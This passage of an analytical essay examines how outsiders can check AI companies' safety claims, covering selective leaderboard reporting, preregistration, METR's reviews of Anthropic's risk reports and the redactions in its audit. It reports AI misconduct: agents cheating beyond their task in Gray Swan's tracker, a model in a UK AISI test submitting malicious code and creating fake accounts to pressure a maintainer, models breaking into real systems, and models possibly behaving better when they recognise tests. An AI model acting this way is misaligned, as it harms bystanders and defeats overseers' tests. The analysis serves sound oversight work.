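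Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, a company that tested 20 versions of varying quality and kept the best gained about 50 points.

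The site's operator disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any provider may test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two scores of the identical model were within the margin of error. The last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that sees both scores and publishes only the higher one benefits from such chance differences.

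LMArena had a better objection to the simulation, which in an earlier version had put the gain at about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argued that the result depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the simulated versions differed in quality. It also argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. On this view, only the part of the gain that comes from luck is bias, and that part shrinks as users cast new votes after the release.

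LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree less than they appear to about how much luck raises the highest score. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For 50 identical models, Singh and colleagues multiply the random error in one score, 6.34 points, by √(2 ln 50), which gives about 18. That formula gives too high a figure for a group this small, because the highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points here. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether real differences between the versions should count.

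LMArena seems right that the number of attempts should not matter to someone choosing a chatbot, provided the company releases the version that won. Meta did not do this with its most prominent entry. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The number of attempts does matter to someone comparing companies, even if the company releases the winner unchanged, because a company with weaker models on average can overtake one that entered only once.

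A developer can also train for the test. Singh and colleagues found that when 70% of a model's fine-tuning data came from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at about 66%. LMArena replied that the result doesn't apply to the live site because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. That objection is fair for the Arena, but many safety tests, like ArenaHard, use fixed questions and an AI judge.

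Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Willison complained that the operator, in its first reply, didn't address companies publishing only their best scores.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets providers test several versions and see the results privately. It marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This is a good way to correct for lucky scores. In the earlier example, if the developer ran one new test, fixed in advance, after the pass it chose to report, and the system passed again, the reader's confidence could rise from 78% to about 94%. But Arena's policy does not require providers to reveal how many versions they discarded, whereas Singh and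 colleagues wanted every score published permanently.

### Reasons to believe a closed report

A reader of a closed report is usually unsure what kind of developer she is dealing with. Suppose it may be candid, in which case it runs one fixed test and reports the result truthfully, or it may report a pass whatever happens. If its candor has nothing to do with whether this particular system is safe, a reported pass moves her from 70% to the following:

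| Chance that the developer would report a pass whatever happened | Reader's estimate after a reported pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 100% | 70% |

Anything that makes the second kind of developer less likely therefore makes the report more informative, even if the test stays secret.

One such thing is an admission against interest, a statement that hurts the person who makes it. American courts sometimes accept such a statement from a witness who cannot testify, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. If the developer has published a failure before, the reader in the example can rule out the possibility that it always reports success, and can go to 92% after its next reported pass. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is a similar but small admission, because LMArena had good reason to prefer zero.

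Real developers are not so neatly divided, and one could admit minor faults to make its larger claims more believable. An admission is stronger evidence of candor when it hurts the company, such as by delaying a release or losing a customer. Anthropic's disclosure that Fable 5.1 handled some harmful requests slightly worse than earlier models is some evidence of candor, but the company risked fairly little by making it.

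A record of accuracy can do more to make a result credible. Suppose the reader begins at 50% in the table, and outsiders then check five of the developer's earlier claims and find them all correct. If a developer that always reports success would be found correct in each check half the time, the chance that this developer is of that kind falls to about 3%, and its next reported pass is almost as strong evidence as one that outsiders can check. A few outside checks can lend credibility to many unchecked results, as long as the developer cannot predict which claims outsiders will examine. A company that has never let anyone check its claims has no such record, however long it has been publishing.

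Penalties for lying also help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, with costly lies in between. If the threat of a fine or lawsuit cut the chance of an automatic pass from 50% to 10%, the reader's estimate would rise from 79% to 89%. But a penalty for lying does not apply to a developer that ran five tests and truthfully reported only one.

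Penalties for withholding information can lead to less disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay buyers damages if he is caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. He discloses less often when the damages are higher or he is more likely to be caught, because buyers who expect compensation have less reason to mark down an asset whose seller says nothing.

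Grossman suggests another way for a seller to back up a claim that is impractical to verify. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so a manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers if its filter let through certain kinds of attack. This promise would cost a developer more if its filter were bad. It would work best for frequent, visible and limited failures. The damage from a catastrophe might exceed everything the company owns, in which case the warranty would be weak evidence of how well the company had guarded against one.

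The most direct remedy for selective reporting is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method before they collect the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues did not require it. Some researchers have argued that it is pointless for experiments on AI, which can cost a dollar and take half a minute. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, and the five-test example supports it. With 20 tests instead of five, an unsafe system would pass at least once 99% of the time, and a developer can run 20 cheap tests in a morning. Because researchers can also experiment first and register afterward, the paper's template includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

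*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a way around p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The team first ran 11 configurations of its method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, it registered the final protocol and the rules for which future models would count, then applied the protocol to six models released later. The team could not have tried the protocol on those models before registering it, because they were not yet available.

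A safety team inside a company has earlier access to its models, so it would have to register before training finished. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. A developer could meet that request while keeping every question secret, by publishing the pass mark, the number of planned runs and the version of the model it will test, then later reporting all the results. Outsiders would still need some assurance that the developer had not swapped the questions in the meantime, which cryptography can help provide.

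## What have outsiders found when they checked companies' safety claims?

Outsiders who have checked AI companies' safety claims have mostly found the conclusions plausible but the arguments for them weak. They have rarely shown that a model was dangerous after its developer called it safe, partly because the worst harms, such as an AI catastrophe, have not happened. The clearest case of an outside check overturning a company's figure comes from medicine.

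### Test reports from 2025

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and publish the results to explain why a release is safe. In mid-2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, read the reports published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that the companies usually gave scores and a verdict without explaining how the scores led to the verdict (Stein-Perlman 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

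OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It published results from four biology tests of o3, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not say what score would have counted as dangerous. Google DeepMind shared six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. Google DeepMind gave no threshold for its hacking tests either, but the scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous.

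Stein-Perlman also thought the companies underestimated their models' abilities. A test shows what a model can do only if the testers help it perform at its best, for instance by giving it suitable tools and several attempts. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already measured 0.51 for the predecessor. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the difference.

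The number of attempts can matter as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts alone can produce a jump this large, since a model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts. Allowing several attempts is the better measure if the user can easily tell which one worked.

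Meta's tests of hacking ability had the largest error. When other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says the model still didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct, although its tests could not have supported it.

These examples don't show how common the problem is. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor testing "cherry-picked" and says the public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The criticism that explanations are missing is stronger, because anyone can look for them in the reports.

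Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. Anthropic's later documents partly do this. For example, the system card for Fable 5.1 explained why Anthropic did not count ten candidate breaks of its filter as failures. Since 2025 Anthropic has also published risk reports, in which it argues at length about how much danger its models pose. The section on misaligned models in the August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight numbered claims and lists four ways it might be wrong. Outsiders can object to a particular step in such an argument, and METR has done so repeatedly.

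### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research group based in Berkeley, California, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models.

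| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR could see | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, plus written and spoken answers | Low risk, but some reasoning may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
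| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Survey questions and other non-public material | Agreed, but the report did not establish it |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Low risk, with doubts about the method |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, and a warning threshold not yet reached | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Low risk, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

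In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions a model took on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They based this partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If so, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning has a good chance of catching a complicated plot.

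METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that the claim did not specify which tasks it covered. METR did not think it applied to simple reasoning, such as a model noticing it is in a test. It also thought Opus 4 could in theory misbehave by something like instinct, without a plan that anyone could read. This only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models gave little reason to expect such behavior. METR found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

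**In March 2026**, METR reviewed a version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but doubted that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior were sensitive enough. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, which suggested that they had missed other cases too.

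Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision. Anthropic's own August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic did not necessarily add this because of METR.

**May 2026.** METR's most critical review was of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, so the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests in this area that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

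The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer that the 16 employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." An employee who thought the chance was 45% would therefore have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. For this reason, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described the survey as weak evidence that the risk was very low, and recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

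Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages and concluded that they had been forecasting something else or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, but it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers is a poor way to correct mistakes, because some of the other 11 may have misread the question too.

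One of the five never gave a direct answer after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," but it had still counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, so it removed this objection from an updated review, but it also published the original review and recommended reading that version.

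METR also objected more broadly that the danger could remain even if AI could not fully automate research. AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. It had similarly written in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

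This evidence came mostly after the release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model. Judging from the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. The same approach would also fail for a model that a company uses only internally, because there would be no public record of its behavior.

**October 2026.** In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz summed up the review as questioning the method but affirming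 that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, as it had in May, but made no redactions either time.

METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February risk report. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had a gap that the company had not noticed for 11 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from already known chemical and biological weapons. A review of the argument might not have found the gap anyway, because finding it would probably have required looking at what the classifier was doing.

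**November 2026.** Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to have specific protections in place by then, including better security against model theft.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best estimate there was slightly below two, and that the company considered this more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

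METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could compare the two versions because it was also investigating the speed of Anthropic's research, as it describes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR told KSL's readers and others that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

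The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate. But 1.97 is too close to 2 to say with any confidence which side of the threshold the company was on, especially since METR later put the speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic still had time to introduce the extra protections, whereas readers told that the factor was "about 2" would have expected it to be doing so already.

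In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

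### What companies leave out

Unlike METR's reviews, which examine one company in depth, the Foundation Model Transparency Index compares many companies. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company out of 100 for what it discloses about its main model, including its training data, computing power, risks, safeguards and how people use it after release.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM did best with 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says those two shared no information about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them.

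The drop from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret, because the researchers also changed some of the questions and companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were not in the 2024 edition. Removing all four would raise the average only to about 55, even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had both scored zero, so their addition doesn't explain the whole decline. But some companies with high scores in 2024 had left the Index, and the new questions may have been harder.

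Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled the reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that submits its own report can gain points by disclosing new information, so a low score may partly reflect a decision not to take part.

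The Index gives points for disclosure, not for accuracy or safety. A company could gain a point for describing a poor test, and Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would not have lost it any points. The Index is more useful for finding companies about which outsiders know almost nothing. Outsiders could not do a review like METR's using xAI's public documents from 2025 if those documents contained no account of the risks to dispute.

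### Testing the models directly

Outsiders can check some claims by testing the released model, without reading the company's documents. For example, they test whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It used another AI system to read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions and mark any cheating. The institute tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how much it overlooked. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its published rates as minimums.

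Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI security services, launched a public comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often each model cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

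The gap between the top three and the bottom two is too large to depend on a few unusual scenarios. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in at least 16. The order of the top three is less certain. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2, so adding or removing a single scenario could change the order. The overall rate also doesn't show whether a model cheats always in one scenario or occasionally in all of them. A customer would want to know, because avoiding one kind of task is easier than checking every task.

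Google's two models also differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another from the same company. This matters when a developer's cheaper models get less outside attention than its best one.

### One incident, two analyses

Outside tests can also be informative when they go wrong. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In October, it published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

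To test whether the model attacked because it took the target to be part of a simulation, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model often described it as harmful, so being able to recognize the harm did not prevent the attacks.

Anthropic noted in its analysis that the test had run with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking, which put part of the responsibility on the test's design. But Anthropic also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty," an admission against its own interest. Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had set up the test, so each had some reason to blame the other. Their agreement that the model behaved badly is therefore more convincing than either account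 alone.

The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may only be better at recognizing tests. METR raised the same doubt about Opus 4.6 in March.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose a company's mistakes. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained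 a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it might not have done so as soon without the request for records. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Critics objected to the letter. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later walked back that interpretation, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

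### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had a similar problem with a secret prediction model several years earlier. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although Epic had not published the model's formula or a full account of its tests.

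Epic measured the model by the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Epic reported figures from 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Their *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) found an area under the curve of only 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

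Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it and that the study had not accounted for this. Tuning the threshold could have produced fewer false alarms or fewer missed cases, but it could not have changed the area under the curve of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients across every possible threshold. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which better explains part of the gap. The model also used doctors' actions, such as ordering antibiotics, as signs of sepsis, and a warning is not much use to a doctor who has already started treatment.

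In October 2022, about 16 months after the outside study, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients before use. The study had found a problem that customers had either missed or not made public.

Wong and colleagues could check Epic's model without its formula because their hospital already had the model's scores and knew which patients had developed sepsis. Outsiders can check an AI filter in much the same way by sending it dangerous requests. But nobody can compare an AI company's estimates of catastrophic risk with thousands of past cases, so METR had to judge the quality of Anthropic's argument, which could be bad even if its conclusion was true.

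### Which companies let reviewers in

All five of METR's reviews of risk reports concern Anthropic. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, also includes other work with developers. In October 2026, for example, one employee of METR and one of the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers from inside the company.

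These companies agreed to take part. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies decide how much access groups such as METR get, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR has still published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred not to see. But a company that expected worse findings could have declined the review.

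The reviewed companies are therefore probably better than average at documenting their safety work, though not necessarily at making safe models. The checks that need no permission partly support this. xAI did not take part in METR's risk assessment, had one of the two lowest scores in the Transparency Index, and makes a model that cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. But Google did take part, and one of its models cheated even more often.

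Selection can also make a company that allows reviews look worse than its competitors. The public knows about Anthropic's miscounted survey answer, its private doubts about whether it had reached a threshold, and a break-in it missed because Anthropic gave outsiders material to check or disclosed the problems itself. A developer that has never let anyone read its risk assessment has no such problems on record, even if it has had more.

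## Can an auditor with confidential access stand in for public evidence?

A reviewer who has seen a company's private data can tell the public whether the company's claims match the data. The public then relies on the reviewer's honesty and judgment instead of the company's. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw more of a leading developer's internal data than any earlier outside reviewer reported seeing, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

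### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Mother Jones, the team had four researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so the investigation took roughly six months of work for one person.

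METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the data Anthropic shared: test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, spending on AI agents, records of how efficient its training methods had become, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

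METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

Confidential access clearly improved this estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the usual rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. An outsider could not have made this correction without access to the unreleased models.

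The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any speed-up) to 2.9 when it tried other reasonable methods. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR settled on a speed-up of around two but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

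METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training computing power faster than before, but it thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is double what employees reported a few months earlier with a previous model. A factor of 12 for individuals can be consistent with a factor of two for the company. If staff work took up 55% of the time needed to improve a model and went 12 times as fast, while training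 runs and other delays took as long as before, the total time would fall by about half. But people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and METR called these self-reports hard to interpret.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was less sure of this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. It might change again if METR saw the data that Anthropic held back.

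### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information before publication, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can follow much of the reasoning behind the 1.9, but they largely have to take METR's word for the finding on bottlenecks, which matters more for predicting what happens next.

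METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. It could also freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and comments elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

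These rights prevent one kind of deception, in which a reader might mistake the published evidence for all the evidence and think METR had reached a strong conclusion from weak data. The reader now knows that METR has further reasons, but still can't tell whether they are good.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, called this a tradeoff, and said Anthropic was still assessing it.

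This is a serious argument. If Anthropic had found that a certain kind of experiment benefited most from AI, a rival that read about it could reorganize its own research within weeks. Publishing the finding would tell the public why progress was accelerating, but it would also speed up progress elsewhere. The argument is weaker for evidence that shows how fast the company is moving but not how it does so, such as a growth rate. A company would also have purely commercial reasons to keep such findings secret. Outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction, because Anthropic made the decision and they can't see the passage.

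METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it into a single picture. Because readers could not weigh the evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, they had to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thought ideal for such important questions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's own team had some internal disagreements. If people who have seen the same data disagree about what it means, another competent team might have reached a different conclusion.

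An auditor can replace public evidence more easily on a question of fact than on a question of scientific judgment. If METR reports that a figure in Anthropic's private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, readers need to trust only that METR did the arithmetic correctly and is telling the truth. Whether progress will soon run into a bottleneck is a scientific judgment, and scientists normally test such judgments by letting people who disagree examine the same data.

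Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a similar distinction six weeks before the report came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she accepted that other scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not outright lying, but she thought they should not have to trust evaluators to make the right call on difficult scientific questions. She argued that published evidence also lets readers tell competent evaluators from those that are too friendly to the company. Rival companies would benefit too, because they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents.

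Cotra did not expect complete openness. METR's August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. METR acknowledged that its November assessment of Anthropic fell short of this standard.

Mother Jones quotes a skeptic of rapid self-improvement who complained that the redacted report "is missing too much." Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but still thought the report was worth having. He also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. A committee could then read the full text in private and judge whether the redactions were justified, and rivals would not get the roadmap McCandlish worried about unless someone on the committee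 leaked it.

### Google's account of its own progress

In October 2026, a few weeks before METR's report, Google DeepMind said that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

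Both reports could be correct, since Google and Anthropic may use AI differently. Both also rest on an index that the company itself built, because METR used Anthropic's scores and Anthropic's version of the index. But at Anthropic, METR could look at the computing figures and rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Readers of Google's report had no such figures to help them judge the company's explanation for Argon.

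On November 29, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This does not strictly contradict the October report, because AI could contribute a great deal while total progress stayed steady if other sources of progress had slowed. The situation could also have changed in the weeks between. A reviewer with METR's access could ask Google which explanation was correct and check the answer against the company's data.

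### Who chooses, pays, redacts and delays

The terms METR has negotiated with AI companies vary, and the early ones gave it very little freedom to publish. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that people should not consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements. Even in October 2026, when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, the company could have vetoed the whole review, but didn't.

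METR had more independence in one respect for the multi-company *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, because none of the four participating companies had the right to approve the final report. The companies gave METR access to internal models and private information, and received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. However, each could remove or anonymize its own non-public information, and could leave silently at any point before approving that information for publication.

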